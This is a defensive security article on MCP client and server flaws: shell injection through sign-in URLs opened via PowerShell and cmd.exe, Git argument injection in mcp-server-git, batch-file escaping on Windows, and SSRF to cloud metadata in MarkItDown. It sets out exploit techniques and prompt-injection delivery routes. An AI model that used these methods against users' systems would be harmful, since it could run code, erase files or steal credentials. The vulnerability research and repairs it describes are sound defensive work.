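A URL parser replaces some characters with a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, and which ones it replaces depends on where they appear. The rules in the current standard from WHATWG have these results for characters that matter to shells:

| Position | Space | `"` | `$`, `(`, `)` | `&` | Backquote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host of an `https` URL | URL rejected | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
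| Path of an `https` URL | `%20` | `%22` | Unchanged | Unchanged | `%60` |
| Query of an `https` URL | `%20` | `%22` | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Fragment of an `https` URL | `%20` | `%22` | Unchanged | Unchanged | `%60` |
| Text after an unfamiliar scheme, such as `example:` | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The parser's rules are meant to let other software split the URL into the same parts again, and a dollar sign, parenthesis or ampersand doesn't interfere with that. The parser even keeps a double quotation mark in a host, and that mark could end a quoted string in a shell command.

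The last row concerns what the standard calls an opaque path. WHATWG lists six "special" schemes, namely `http`, `https`, `ws`, `wss`, `ftp` and `file`, whose structure the parser knows. With any other scheme, if no forward slash follows the colon, the parser treats the text up to the first question mark or hash sign as a single unit. It then encodes only control characters and characters outside ASCII. (JFrog describes the condition as the absence of a backslash, but under the standard the forward slash decides.)

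Before anyone attacked mcp-remote, van Kesteren (2024), an editor of the URL standard, acknowledged that leaving spaces unencoded in opaque paths had caused problems, but thought that encoding them would probably break compatibility. The current standard encodes such a space only if it comes directly before a question mark or hash sign. Developers who need the other spaces encoded have to do it themselves.

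One step in the sign-in code happens to encode shell syntax. When a program changes a URL through `searchParams`, JavaScript rewrites the entire query and encodes everything in the names and values except letters, digits and four punctuation marks. So a PowerShell expression in the query of the server's address would have reached `open` in a harmless form. This step doesn't encode the host, path or fragment, and the published attacks put their shell syntax in those parts or in an opaque path.

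WHATWG's URL standard states that "the security of a URL is a function of its environment". It warns that software receiving a URL should never trust the software that passed it on, because the URL may have come from an untrusted source. In mcp-remote, the URL parser worked correctly, but the environment included PowerShell.

### Windows compared with macOS and Linux

The `open` package runs the system's `open` command on macOS and `xdg-open` on Linux. Both commands receive the link as an argument, and JFrog found that no shell interprets it, so a PowerShell or bash expression in the link remains text.

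A `file:` address is still dangerous on macOS and Linux because the command that receives it may run the file. JFrog reports that an attacker could start programs on these systems but had little control over their arguments. Its researchers demonstrated full command execution on Windows and say it "may be achievable" on macOS and Linux with more research.

A developer who works on a Mac could therefore test mcp-remote thoroughly and never see the worst of the flaw. JFrog's short advisory, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), could also mislead someone who used it as a test case, because its only example is a `file:` address. A client that refused `file:` would pass that test, but PowerShell would still evaluate an expression in an `http` link.

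Glen Maddern, the main maintainer of mcp-remote, fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16. JFrog also advises users to connect only to servers they trust, and only over HTTPS. HTTPS prevents interception on the local network, but an attacker who has taken over a trusted server can still send the malicious address.

### Claude Code checked the scheme

Claude Code's developers had anticipated part of the problem. According to Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025), version 1.0.53 refused any sign-in address that did not begin with `http://` or `https://`. This would have stopped the `file:` addresses and the invented scheme that JFrog used against mcp-remote. The code that opened the link on Windows then went through three versions, shown here with simplified names:

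```js
// Version 1.0.53
execFileSync("cmd.exe", ["/c", "start", "", link]);

// Version 1.0.54
await execFileAsync("powershell.exe",
  ["-NoProfile", "-Command", `Start-Process "${link}"`], { shell: false });

// The final repair
await execFileAsync("rundll32", ["url,OpenURL", link]);
```

All three use a form of `execFile` and an argument list, which normally keeps a value away from a shell. In the first version, however, `execFile` starts cmd.exe, which is itself a shell, and the `/c` option makes it interpret the rest of its command line as a command. On Windows, Node.js has to join the list into one string, and it puts quotation marks only around items that are empty or contain a space, a tab or a quotation mark. A parsed `https` URL rarely contains any of these characters, so cmd.exe usually receives it unquoted.

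An ampersand is legal almost anywhere in a URL, and in cmd.exe it separates commands. Veria Labs put an ampersand followed by the name of a program in the path of an `http` address. cmd.exe opened the first part of the address in the browser and then ran the program. The scheme check had correctly accepted the address because it began with `http://`.

Ordinary sign-in links have several parameters, so in the simplified code cmd.exe would cut them off at the first ampersand, much as the Unix shell did with the shop's search address. The change *fix: preserve Windows cmd start URL quoting* addressed the same symptom in Clawdbot, an AI agent later renamed OpenClaw. It puts quotation marks around links opened through cmd.exe so that they keep their OAuth parameters. The changelog describes this as a setup fix and does not mention security.

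Putting an untrusted link in quotation marks would not make it safe in cmd.exe, which still replaces a variable name between two percent signs with the variable's value. URL parsers don't change percent signs, so a malicious server could put %NAME% in the path of its sign-in address, where NAME is an environment variable. The browser would then send the variable's value, which might be an API key, to the attacker's site.

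Version 1.0.54 replaced cmd.exe with PowerShell and put the link in double quotation marks. PowerShell treats a quoted ampersand as text, so the first attack no longer worked. But PowerShell still evaluated any expression in the link, as it had with mcp-remote. The code contains the setting `shell: false`, which only stops Node.js from adding its own shell. It has no effect on PowerShell, because the developer chose to start that program.

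Veria Labs put its PowerShell expression in the fragment of an `http` address. PowerShell can call functions with parentheses, so the expression needed no spaces and the parser's treatment of them didn't matter. Because an `http` address worked, JFrog's invented scheme was convenient but not necessary. An attacker could still have run commands through mcp-remote if it had accepted only `http` and `https`.

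A fragment also leaves the rest of the link working, so the browser can open a normal-looking sign-in page while the command runs, and the victim may not notice anything.

JFrog published its account of PowerShell and `$(...)` on 9 July 2025. Three days later, Veria Labs reported the Claude Code flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne, a company that manages vulnerability reports. HackerOne's staff closed the report as a duplicate, but Anthropic reopened it the next day and later paid a $3,700 reward.

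### Four repairs

Cloudflare's library use-mcp, which websites use to connect to MCP servers, had the problem in the browser because it passed the server's address directly to `window.open`. A browser runs the text after `javascript:` as a script, without involving a shell. The script has access to the page that opened the window, so a malicious server could take over the user's session on that site. Veria Labs reported this on 19 June 2025, and Cloudflare released a fix on 30 June.

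The fix is a package called `strict-url-sanitise`, which checks the scheme and rejects `javascript:` addresses. This prevents the attack in a browser, because only the scheme makes the browser run the address as code. The protection depends on the client calling the sanitiser every time it opens a link from a server.

Cherry Studio, a desktop client for language models, later adopted the same package. Its problem was harder because it used `open`, so it also had to deal with PowerShell. Obsidian Security recommends `strict-url-sanitise` to developers who need to encode the unsafe characters in a link. Encoding can work for PowerShell because a URL doesn't need a literal dollar sign, and most websites treat `%24` the same way. It can't work for an unquoted link in cmd.exe, because if the ampersands in the query were encoded, the website would receive one long parameter instead of several,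 and sign-in would fail.

ChatGPT's website also passed the server's address to `window.open`, but Veria Labs could not run a script there. The site's Content Security Policy, a list of rules for which scripts the browser may run, blocked both `javascript:` and `data:` addresses. Such a policy protects a web page even if a developer forgets to check a link, but it doesn't protect a command-line program that passes the link to PowerShell.

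Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, used the `open` package and was vulnerable to the same attack as Claude Code 1.0.54. Google replaced the package with its own code, which still uses PowerShell but doubles every apostrophe in the link. PowerShell evaluates nothing inside single quotation marks and reads a doubled apostrophe there as a literal one, so the link can't end the string that contains it.

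Veria Labs thinks this escaping works but isn't very robust, which seems fair. It is correct only for PowerShell and only inside single quotation marks. If someone later changes those to double quotation marks, the code will still double the apostrophes, and the attack will work again. PowerShell also accepts typographic apostrophes as quotation marks, so doubling only the plain ones is safe only if a URL parser has already converted the link to ASCII.

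Anthropic's final fix starts `rundll32`, a Windows program that calls the system library function `OpenURL`. This function passes the link to whatever program Windows associates with it, so neither cmd.exe nor PowerShell reads the link. Anthropic kept the scheme check.

The fourth repair is in the TypeScript SDK, which many clients share. arjunkmrm (2025) first proposed that the SDK accept only `http` and `https` in sign-in metadata, and named `javascript:`, `data:` and `file:` as dangerous. Another developer, paoloricciuti, asked whether some sign-in servers might need a scheme of their own. He mentioned `raycast://`, which opens the desktop application Raycast, but noted that it returns the user to the application after sign-in and doesn't open the sign-in page. arjunkmrm still narrowed the proposal to a block on `javascript:`. A maintainer then moved the check to the code that parses the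 metadata, so that clients would not have to repeat it wherever they used an address. Model Context Protocol's *Releases* lists the change in version 1.17.4.

The Go SDK copied the list of blocked schemes (`javascript`, `data` and `vbscript`). In the discussion of that change, jba (2025) did not know whether other schemes belonged on the list, and noted that the TypeScript developers had not explained where it came from. A reviewer, rolandshoemaker, guessed that some servers might use an application's own scheme, but worried that attackers could use such schemes too. The developers merged the change the next day and left the comments for later.

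The blocklist omits `file`, although JFrog's first exploit of mcp-remote used it and arjunkmrm had named it at the start. Veria Labs calls the SDK's change the most impactful of the repairs because it protected several tools at once, including MCP Inspector. Inspector, a tool for testing servers, has a web page and a local process that starts programs for the page. A script from a `javascript:` address could read the page's access token and have that process run any program. The blocklist stops this attack, but it doesn't protect a desktop client that sends links to PowerShell, because such a client can be attacked through an ordinary `http` address, as Claude Code was.

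Obsidian Security sees no reason for a sign-in page to use any scheme except `http` or `https`. If that is right, allowing only those two would have barely affected users and would have blocked `file`, as well as schemes that nobody thought to block.

### Why the scheme check is still necessary without a shell

Operating systems' link-opening functions select a program based on the link's scheme. That might be a browser, an email client or, for `file:`, whatever normally opens that type of file. If the file is itself a program, opening it may run it.

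Obsidian Security found this problem in the code editors VS Code and Windsurf. It notes that standard functions such as Electron's `shell.openExternal` and Python's `webbrowser.open` are not vulnerable to command injection. (Electron is a framework for building desktop applications, and "shell" here refers to the desktop, not a command interpreter.) These functions could still run a file on the user's machine if a malicious server supplied a `file:` address.

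Operating systems often, but not always, ask for confirmation before running a file. On macOS, a script with the `.command` extension could run without such a prompt. An `smb:` address can point to a file on another computer, so the attacker doesn't need to place anything on the victim's disk first. The system usually displays a warning in that case, but people who see many warnings may click through it.

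The next table applies several measures to a Windows client that would otherwise put the link in double quotation marks in a PowerShell command.

| Measure | `file:` link to a local program | Invented scheme with a PowerShell expression | `https` link with a PowerShell expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block `javascript`, `data` and `vbscript` | Program runs | Expression runs | Expression runs |
| Allow only `http` and `https` | Client refuses | Client refuses | Expression runs |
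| Escape the link for PowerShell | Program runs | Expression stays text | Browser opens |
| Use no shell | Program runs | Expression stays text | Browser opens |
| Use no shell and allow only `http` and `https` | Client refuses | Client refuses | Browser opens |

Escaping special characters and removing the shell give the same results in the table. Neither changes the first column, because a `file:` link needs no special characters. Claude Code 1.0.53 and 1.0.54 correspond to the second row, and the final repair corresponds to the last row.

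The scheme check works here because the scheme largely determines what the operating system does with the link. The same check could not make cmd.exe or PowerShell safe, because their behaviour depended on characters elsewhere in the link.

A scheme check also has to cover every route to the operating system. Developers can easily miss one, as happened with DeepChat, a desktop chat application built with Electron. After a flaw in 2025, its developers added an allowlist in front of `shell.openExternal`. The security company SecureLayer7 listed the permitted schemes as `http`, `https`, `mailto`, `tel` and DeepChat's own, and judged that the fix limited the attack but did not fully address it.

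OSV's *CVE-2026-43899* describes how some links could still bypass DeepChat's scheme check. The check was in one script, but links that opened in a new window went through a different part of the program, which called `shell.openExternal` directly. An attacker could get such a link into the chat as part of a model's reply. The developers fixed this in version 1.0.4-beta.1. Using a single function to open links throughout the application would have made the omission less likely.

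### Similar flaws in other clients

The TypeScript SDK leaves `redirectToAuthorization` to each client, so different developers could each make the same mistake. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9262* (2025) records command injection in a function of that name in mcp-cli, a command-line client by the developer wong2. According to the entry, the developer did not respond to the report. NVD's *CVE-2025-58062 Detail* describes an attack through `open()` on Windows in openmcp-client, a VS Code extension. Vulners' *CVE-2025-61591 Cursor CLI's Cursor Agent MCP OAuth2 Communication is Vulnerable* covers command injection during sign-in in versions 1.7 and below of Cursor's command-line tool.

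The flaw in mcp-remote received a severity score of 9.6, while the one in mcp-cli received 5.6 under the same major version of the scoring system and 2.9 under a newer one. The scorers of the mcp-cli flaw considered the attack difficult, although someone had already published a working example. A team that fixes only flaws with high scores might leave the mcp-cli flaw in place.

The problem continued in 2026. In *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare*, a review of sign-in for MCP, the security company Doyensec lists the opening of links among the weaknesses that attackers can exploit. It suggests that every step of the sign-in process could be called an injection point. Doyensec believes that strict validation and sanitisation could prevent most of the serious outcomes, but admits that they are hard to apply across such a long exchange. For the link itself, Claude Code's experience suggests removing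 the shell first, which leaves fewer attacks for validation to block.

In October 2026, the flaw appeared in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026), a malicious server could run code when a developer started to sign in on Windows or in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). WSL runs Linux programs inside Windows and lets them start Windows programs, so a client there can identify its system as Linux and still pass a link to PowerShell. A developer who tests only on an ordinary Linux machine may therefore miss the problem.

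OpenCode's developers had already patched the flaw by then. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Pillar Security that the developers had done so silently and left users unaware of the risk. A silent patch protects people who update anyway, but it gives those who stay on an older version for stability no reason to update. Claude Code and Gemini CLI update automatically, so this is less of a concern for their users.

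A client that opens an `https` link without a shell can still send the user to a malicious page. Obsidian Security points out that a malicious server can supply the address of a fake sign-in page, which users may trust because they trust the server. In the discussion of the TypeScript SDK, arjunkmrm argued that a malicious web page is less dangerous than a `javascript:` address because the browser keeps the page's scripts away from the client's data. The browser does isolate the scripts, but it doesn't stop a user from typing a password into the page.

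An attacker doesn't always need a fake page to steal credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in the official Python library that let a malicious server redirect the OAuth exchange and steal credentials. The library's developers fixed it in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. An attacker's address can begin with `https`, so a client also has to check that a server is entitled to the credentials before sending them.

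## Tools that avoid the shell and still misread their input

Claude Code's final repair worked because neither cmd.exe nor PowerShell parsed the link any more. But even when a tool starts a program without a shell, an outsider's value can change what the program does. An argument list keeps values separate but doesn't mark which are options and which are data, and most command-line programs treat a string that begins with a dash as an option. In argument injection, an attacker uses this rule to add an option to a command that the developer chose. The damage depends on what that program's options can do.

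### A branch name that Git read as an option

Git, the version-control program, has many options, some of which write files. Anthropic's mcp-server-git lets a model use Git through tools. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) describes the server as a reference implementation, meant to show developers how to expose repositories to agents safely. Other developers are therefore likely to copy its code, including its mistakes.

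The server's `git_diff` tool compares the files in a repository with a branch or commit that the caller names. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, an account by the security company that found the flaw, reproduces the original function. Its body was a single line:

```python
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

`repo.git` belongs to GitPython, a Python library that starts the `git` program with an argument list and no shell. A semicolon or dollar sign in `target` was therefore harmless, but a leading dash was not. Here are the lists that Git would receive for an ordinary call and for a hostile one, with a vertical bar between items:

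```text
git | diff | --unified=3 | main
git | diff | --unified=3 | --output=report.txt
```

The second list contains no branch name. `--output` is a documented option that makes Git write the comparison to a file the caller chooses. Cyata found that the comparison is usually empty, so Git erases the file's contents. An attacker could do this to any file the server had permission to write, inside or outside the repository.

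The other value in that line, `context_lines`, could not do the same harm because it is attached to `--unified=`. Whatever it contains stays part of that argument, where Git expects a number.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) describes the same flaw in `git_checkout`, the tool that switches branches. An option such as `--force` makes `git checkout` discard uncommitted changes. The entry rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on data integrity and none on confidentiality.

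An attacker could supply the value through prompt injection, for example in a README file or a bug description. A person asked to approve a comparison of two versions has little reason to expect a file to disappear. The server now labels `git_diff` as read-only, which would have been wrong before the fix.

Cyata's researchers achieved the code execution mentioned in their title through another tool, `git_init`, which could turn any folder into a repository. `git_diff` alone didn't allow it. Git's configuration can name commands that Git runs through a shell when it stages files or checks them out. An attacker who could also write files, perhaps through a second MCP server, could add such a command to that configuration.

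Cyata reported the problem with `git_diff` on 6 July 2025, and Anthropic committed a fix on 17 December. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the original record from that day, recommends updating to version 2025.12.17 "when it is released". GitLab's later text gives 2025.12.18 as the first safe version. A scanner that uses the earlier number might therefore approve a version that GitLab counts as vulnerable.

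### Two checks in the repair

The repaired function, which appears in Glama's *git_diff*, still starts the same program in the same way. The developers added two checks before the call, shown here with a shorter error message:

```python
if target.startswith("-"):
    raise BadName("Invalid target")
repo.rev_parse(target)   # raises BadName unless this is a real Git reference
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
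```

The first check rejects any input that Git could interpret as an option. This barely restricts users, because Git normally doesn't allow them to create a branch whose name begins with a dash.

The second check looks the value up in the repository. This check alone would have stopped the published attack, since repositories don't usually have a branch called `--output=report.txt`. But a branch can be a small file inside the `.git` folder, so an attacker who can write files with another tool could create one with that name. A comment in the code gives this as the reason for refusing dashes as well.

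The lookup also catches values that don't name a commit or branch. `git diff` may treat such a value as a file path and return a different comparison from the one in the tool's description. But a lookup for a single reference can reject ranges such as `main..feature`, which Git accepts.

This is input validation, and it works much better than the URL checks in the earlier cases. The first check applies Git's rule for recognising options, and the second tests whether the value meets the tool's stated requirement.

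Neither check controls which repository the tool opens. Each call supplies its own `repo_path`, and the server originally ignored the `--repository` setting that was supposed to restrict it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists this as a separate flaw, also fixed in version 2025.12.18. The restriction is still optional, and without `--repository` the server reads and writes any Git repository its process can reach, according to its current instructions on Glama. A call with a valid branch name can therefore still reveal changes in the wrong project.

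### The double-dash separator

Many programs accept the argument `--` to mark the end of the options. They treat everything after it as data, even a string that begins with a dash. The POSIX guidelines for command-line programs include this convention. A developer who uses it doesn't have to refuse legitimate values that begin with a dash.

Git is an exception because `git diff` uses the double dash to separate commits from file paths, so `git diff -- main` shows changes to a file named `main`. Putting the double dash before `target` would have stopped the attack but broken the tool. Newer versions of Git provide `--end-of-options` for this purpose, but it may not work on a server that runs whatever copy of Git the user has installed. Rejecting any `target` that starts with a dash works with every version.

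Other programs recognise the double-dash separator, but it gives them little protection. GNU `find`, which searches for files, takes a list of folders followed by a search expression, and a leading dash marks the start of the expression. A folder name that begins with a dash can therefore end the list, even after a double dash. The manual recommends putting `./` before a doubtful path, or using an absolute path, so that the first character is never a dash.

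The double dash also has no effect on anything before it. If a tool lets the model supply extra options, they have to go before the double dash, where the program will act on them. An option's value has to go there too, and is safest attached to the option's name, like the number after `--unified=`. Programs may also read options from configuration files and environment variables, which the argument list doesn't control.

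A program whose usual purpose is harmless can still be unsafe. `git diff` normally only displays text, so a developer could easily put it on a list of commands that need no approval. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) reports that the company's researchers got past such lists in three agent platforms.

### A search tool that treats every phrase as text

Suppose a tool called `search_notes` searches a folder of weather notes with `grep`, a program that prints the lines in which it finds a pattern. A first version might use this argument list:

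```python
["grep", "-rn", phrase, "."]
```

The options `-rn` make `grep` search subfolders and print line numbers, and the full stop stands for the current folder. The tool runs `grep` without a shell. A user asks for every note that mentions a temperature of -5.

`grep` treats `-5` as a request for five lines of context around each match. It then uses the only other argument, the full stop, as the pattern, which matches any character. Because no folder is specified, GNU `grep` searches the current one. The tool returns nearly everything in the notes to the model, with nothing to indicate which part the user wanted.

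Putting the phrase last wouldn't help, because GNU programs usually accept options after other arguments. The following version does:

```python
def search_notes(phrase: str) -> str:
    if not phrase or "\n" in phrase:
        raise ValueError("Enter a phrase on one line")
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["grep", "-rnF", "--", phrase, "."],
        cwd=NOTES_FOLDER, capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10)
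    return result.stdout
```

The developer sets all the options in advance and puts the separator after them. The added `F` makes `grep` search for the exact phrase. Without it, `grep` would still interpret the phrase as a regular expression.

| Phrase | First version finds | Second version finds |
|---|---|---|
| `rain` | Lines containing "rain" | Lines containing "rain" |
| `-5` | Nearly every line | Lines containing "-5" |
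| `3.5` | Lines containing "3.5", but also "345" | Lines containing "3.5" |
| Nothing | Every line | The tool refuses |

The check at the top is still necessary because an empty phrase matches every line, and `grep` treats a line break as a boundary between two phrases, either of which may match. No separator changes either behavior. But the check can be short because it only has to cover how `grep` interprets a phrase. It doesn't need to refuse dashes, dollar signs or semicolons, which somebody might want to find.

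If the tool also let the caller choose the folder, the separator would keep the folder's name from being read as an option, but it wouldn't stop `..` in the path from leading outside `NOTES_FOLDER`. The tool would also have to resolve the path and check that it was still inside that folder. The URL in Framelink's repaired curl call needs no separator, because it can't begin with a dash.

### On Windows, the list becomes one string

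All of this assumes that the program receives the list the developer wrote. On Windows, it receives one string and has to divide it into arguments itself. *CVE-2024-24576* (Albini, 2024), a security advisory for the programming language Rust, explains that this usually works because most programs divide the string with the same standard C code, so a language's library can add quotation marks and backslashes the way that code expects.

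cmd.exe has its own rules, and Windows needs cmd.exe to run a batch file. When a program asks the system function `CreateProcess` to start a `.bat` or `.cmd` file, Windows starts cmd.exe and gives it the command line, even if the developer has turned shells off.

This problem was known before 2024. eryksun (2018) wrote in Python's bug tracker that running a batch script directly carries the same security risks as `shell=True`, and saw no simple workaround. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, notes that Microsoft documented some of the escaping problems as early as 2011.

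The problem with batch files became widely known on 9 April 2024, when *BatBadBut*, by the security engineer RyotaK (2024), showed that it affected many programming languages. A language's library typically escapes a double quotation mark in an argument by putting a backslash before it. cmd.exe doesn't treat the backslash as an escape character, so it takes the mark as the end of the quoted text, and an ampersand after that point starts a new command.

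Handling quotation marks correctly isn't enough either, because cmd.exe replaces variables with their values before it does any other parsing. RyotaK found a five-step method for escaping an argument, but it also depends on two Windows registry settings, and RyotaK was unsure whether it was the best method. A double-dash separator doesn't help, because cmd.exe interprets the whole line before the batch file receives any arguments.

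Most applications never pass an untrusted value to a batch file, and RyotaK says the flaw doesn't affect them. But a developer may run a batch file without knowing it. Some languages look for a command under several file extensions, so a request to run `test` can start `test.bat` if the search finds that file first. RyotaK therefore advises writing the full name, `test.exe`.

Other commands are batch files by design. On Windows, npm's command is `npm.cmd`, so the deliberately vulnerable package lookup that Snyk published would be harder to fix there than on Linux. In Node.js versions released before April 2024, replacing the command string with `execFile("npm.cmd", ["view", packageName])` would still have passed the package name to a shell.

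### How the programming languages responded

Language developers disagreed about who was responsible for fixing this. RyotaK's list from the day of publication shows patches for Rust, Node.js, PHP and Haskell, and documentation changes for Go, Python, Ruby and Erlang. Java's developers decided not to fix it.

Rust's developers had promised in the documentation that no shell would evaluate arguments, so they treated the failure as a flaw in the language's own library. CVE-2024-24576 covers only Rust's case. Albini rates the flaw critical for programs that run batch files with untrusted arguments and says nothing else is at risk. RyotaK warns developers against applying a library's severity score to their own applications, because the scorers assume the worst possible use of the library.

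Rust's developers could not find an escaping method that was correct in every case, so Rust 1.77.2 improved the escaping and returned an error for any argument it could not make safe. It applied these rules only if the file's name ended in `.bat` or `.cmd`. Windows ignores spaces and full stops at the end of a file name, so a name with an extra full stop got past this check and still ran as a batch file. According to the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024), version 1.81.0 fixed this in September 2024.

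Node.js went further and refused to start batch files unless the developer turned on the `shell` option. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36138* (2024) records that its first attempt was also incomplete because it did not properly handle every possible batch-file extension.

The refusal broke working programs. In the bug report *Spawning some commands on windows fails with error EINVAL in Node 20*, a command that printed npm's version number worked in Node.js 20.12.1 and failed in 20.12.2. Many developers responded by setting `shell: true`. Node.js 24 warns about that setting, as the developer hyrious found when trying to run `npm install` on Windows without an error or a warning. A change to the JavaScript library graphql-js, *avoid spawn with shell*, quotes the warning that with this option "the arguments are not escaped, only concatenated".

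The refusal still seems the better default because it turns a hidden danger into a visible error, but it should have come with a safe alternative.

`npm.cmd` is a short batch file that starts Node.js with npm's own JavaScript file. A tool can instead start `node.exe` with that JavaScript file directly, so the package name reaches npm without passing through cmd.exe. The name still needs protection against a leading dash.

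At the end of 2026, support for batch files differs by language. In Node.js, `execFile` cannot launch them. Rust still allows them, but *std/process.rs* warns that the characters it refuses may change between releases and that it may drop support altogether. Python's suggestion to consider `shell=True` for batch files contradicts Node.js's warning about its own `shell` option, so a developer who applies one language's advice to the other will get it wrong. The shared record for the flaw at GCVE (2024), updated in November 2025, still lists every version of Go as vulnerable.

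### Using a library or an API instead

A tool that doesn't start another program avoids the problems with command-line options and batch files. Snyk's package lookup doesn't need npm, because the npm registry accepts ordinary web requests. On both Windows and Linux, the tool could encode the package name, add it to the registry's address and fetch the result with a native HTTP library. The developer would then have to reimplement whatever npm does with the user's configuration, such as finding a company's private registry and signing in to it.

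Developers can't tell from a library's name whether it avoids the command line. Code calls GitPython like any other Python library, but `repo.git.diff` starts the `git` program and passes it the arguments. Developers have to check what a function does before they rely on it to keep input off the command line.

mcp-server-git also shows what a real library call can cost. Its `git_add` tool, which selects files for the next commit, used GitPython's `repo.index.add()` instead of running `git add`. That removed the risk of argument injection. But the `git` program refuses to add files from outside the repository, and GitLab's list of advisories explains that the library function did not enforce this boundary for relative paths. A caller could use `../` to add a private file from elsewhere on the machine, and a later commit and push could then publish it.

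GitLab rates the severity of this flaw, CVE-2026-27735, at 8.1, higher than the argument injection in `git_diff`. Version 2026.1.14 fixed it. Decades-old programs often contain checks that people don't think about until a replacement lacks them, so a developer who replaces a program with a library should list the input the program rejected and test whether the library rejects it too.

A hosting service's API can compare two published commits without running Git on the user's machine, but it can't include changes that the user hasn't uploaded. It also needs a network connection and an access token. A branch name must be encoded before it goes into a web address, much as Figma's file keys had to be.

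For `search_notes`, a few lines of Python that open each file and look for the phrase would replace `grep` entirely. They would be slower on a very large collection, and the developer would have to handle unreadable files and unusual text encodings, but these drawbacks are minor for a folder of weather notes. Replacing the full range of Git's features would take much more work, so it may be more reliable to call Git with a fixed set of options and a strict check on each value, perhaps inside a sandbox.

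## MarkItDown's unrestricted access to web addresses and files

Microsoft's MarkItDown fetches web pages with a native HTTP library, so a web address in a tool call never reaches a shell or another program's options. But researchers reported in January 2026 that its MCP server would open any address it received, which could let an attacker obtain a company's cloud credentials.

MarkItDown is a Python library that converts PDFs, Office documents, web pages and other files into Markdown, a simple text format that language models process well. TypingMind's *Markitdown* lists 186,200 GitHub stars. Its MCP server is a separate package with far fewer users. Cloudsmith's *markitdown-mcp* lists 4,804 downloads a week.

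### What happens to an address

The server offers one tool, `convert_to_markdown`, with one argument, `uri`. (URI is a broader term that includes URLs.) According to the server's README in Glama's *markitdown-mcp*, the argument can be any `http:`, `https:`, `file:` or `data:` address. The handler passes it to the library function `convert_uri`, which, in simplified form, works like this:

```python
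uri = uri.strip()
if uri.startswith("file:"):
    host, path = file_uri_to_path(uri)
    if host and host != "localhost":
        raise ValueError("Unsupported file URI")
    return convert_local(path)                 # opens and reads the file
elif uri.startswith("http:") or uri.startswith("https:"):
    response = session.get(uri, stream=True)   # the requests library
    response.raise_for_status()
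    return convert_response(response)
```

A `data:` address contains its own content, so converting it involves neither the network nor the disk.

Suppose a model passes MarkItDown the address `https://shop.example/terms.pdf`. The `requests` library looks up the host, connects and downloads the file into memory. MarkItDown identifies the file as a PDF, extracts the text and returns it to the model as Markdown. The code never checks which machine `shop.example` points to, and `requests` follows any redirect to another address. The code also sets no time limit or maximum size for the download.

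### A request from the tool's place on the network

In SSRF, the attacker chooses the destination, but the tool makes the request from its own place on the network. The same address can therefore lead the tool somewhere the attacker could never go:

| Address | Opened on the attacker's computer | Opened by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| `http://127.0.0.1:8080/` | A service on the attacker's computer | A service on the tool's machine |
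| `http://10.0.0.12/` | A machine on the attacker's own network, if there is one | A machine on the company's internal network |
| `http://169.254.169.254/` | Usually nothing | The cloud provider's metadata service, if the tool runs in the cloud |
| `file:///home/ana/notes.txt` | A file on the attacker's disk | A file on the tool's disk |

A firewall doesn't help, because the request looks like ordinary traffic from a machine inside the network. Many internal services also have no login page, since their owners assume that anyone who can connect is allowed to use them.

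A tool for reading pages that has an SSRF flaw returns the whole response, while some other programs with the flaw reveal only whether the request succeeded. *Otto Support*, from the security company Bishop Fox, notes that MCP servers are particularly exposed to SSRF because fetching content is among the most common things they do.

### Credentials from the metadata service

A program on a rented cloud machine often needs other services, such as file storage. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls such a machine an EC2 instance, and an administrator can attach a role to it instead of saving a password on it. Programs on the instance then get temporary credentials for that role from the instance metadata service at `169.254.169.254`, an address that works only from the instance.

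The original version of the service, IMDSv1, accepts requests from anyone who can connect to it. One ordinary GET request returns the role's name. A second, with the name added to the address, returns an access key, a secret key and a session token. Anyone who has all three can act as the role until these credentials expire, typically after some hours, and can then repeat the request to get new ones. MarkItDown treats the reply as a plain text document and returns it like any other. *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a post on a security blog, calls the breach at the American bank Capital One the canonical example of cloud credentials lost through SSRF.

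The attack requires a server that runs on EC2, a role attached to the instance and a metadata service that still accepts IMDSv1. The request fails on a laptop. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways for Cloud*, a news report on the findings of the security company BlueRock, says the theft could lead to the compromise of a full cloud account. That is the worst case, because the outcome depends on the role's privileges, as Bishop Fox points out. If the role can only read one folder of product photos, the attacker gains access only to those photos.

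The newer version, IMDSv2, requires its own session token. A program must first send a PUT request with a header that sets how long the token lasts, then include the returned token in a header of every later request. `convert_to_markdown` lets a caller choose the address but not the method or headers, so it can't obtain or use a token. The metadata service rejects its GET request, so no credentials leave the machine.

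IMDSv2 blocks this attack only if the administrator requires it. If the instance also accepts IMDSv1, the attacker can use that instead. According to Petri, most AWS instances still relied on IMDSv1 in early 2026. The security company Tenable notes that AWS provides tools for enforcing IMDSv2. Even with IMDSv2 enforced, the attack would work if a fetching tool let the model set the method and headers. It would also work through command injection, since a shell command can send both of the requests IMDSv2 requires. IMDSv2 also doesn't protect other machines on the internal network.

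### The same mistake on disk

For a `file:` address, `convert_uri` rejects any named host except `localhost`, then opens whatever path follows. The operating system checks whether the server may read the file, but nothing checks whether the person or text that supplied the address should have that access. The request can therefore read any file the server can read, just as a web request can reach any address the server can reach.

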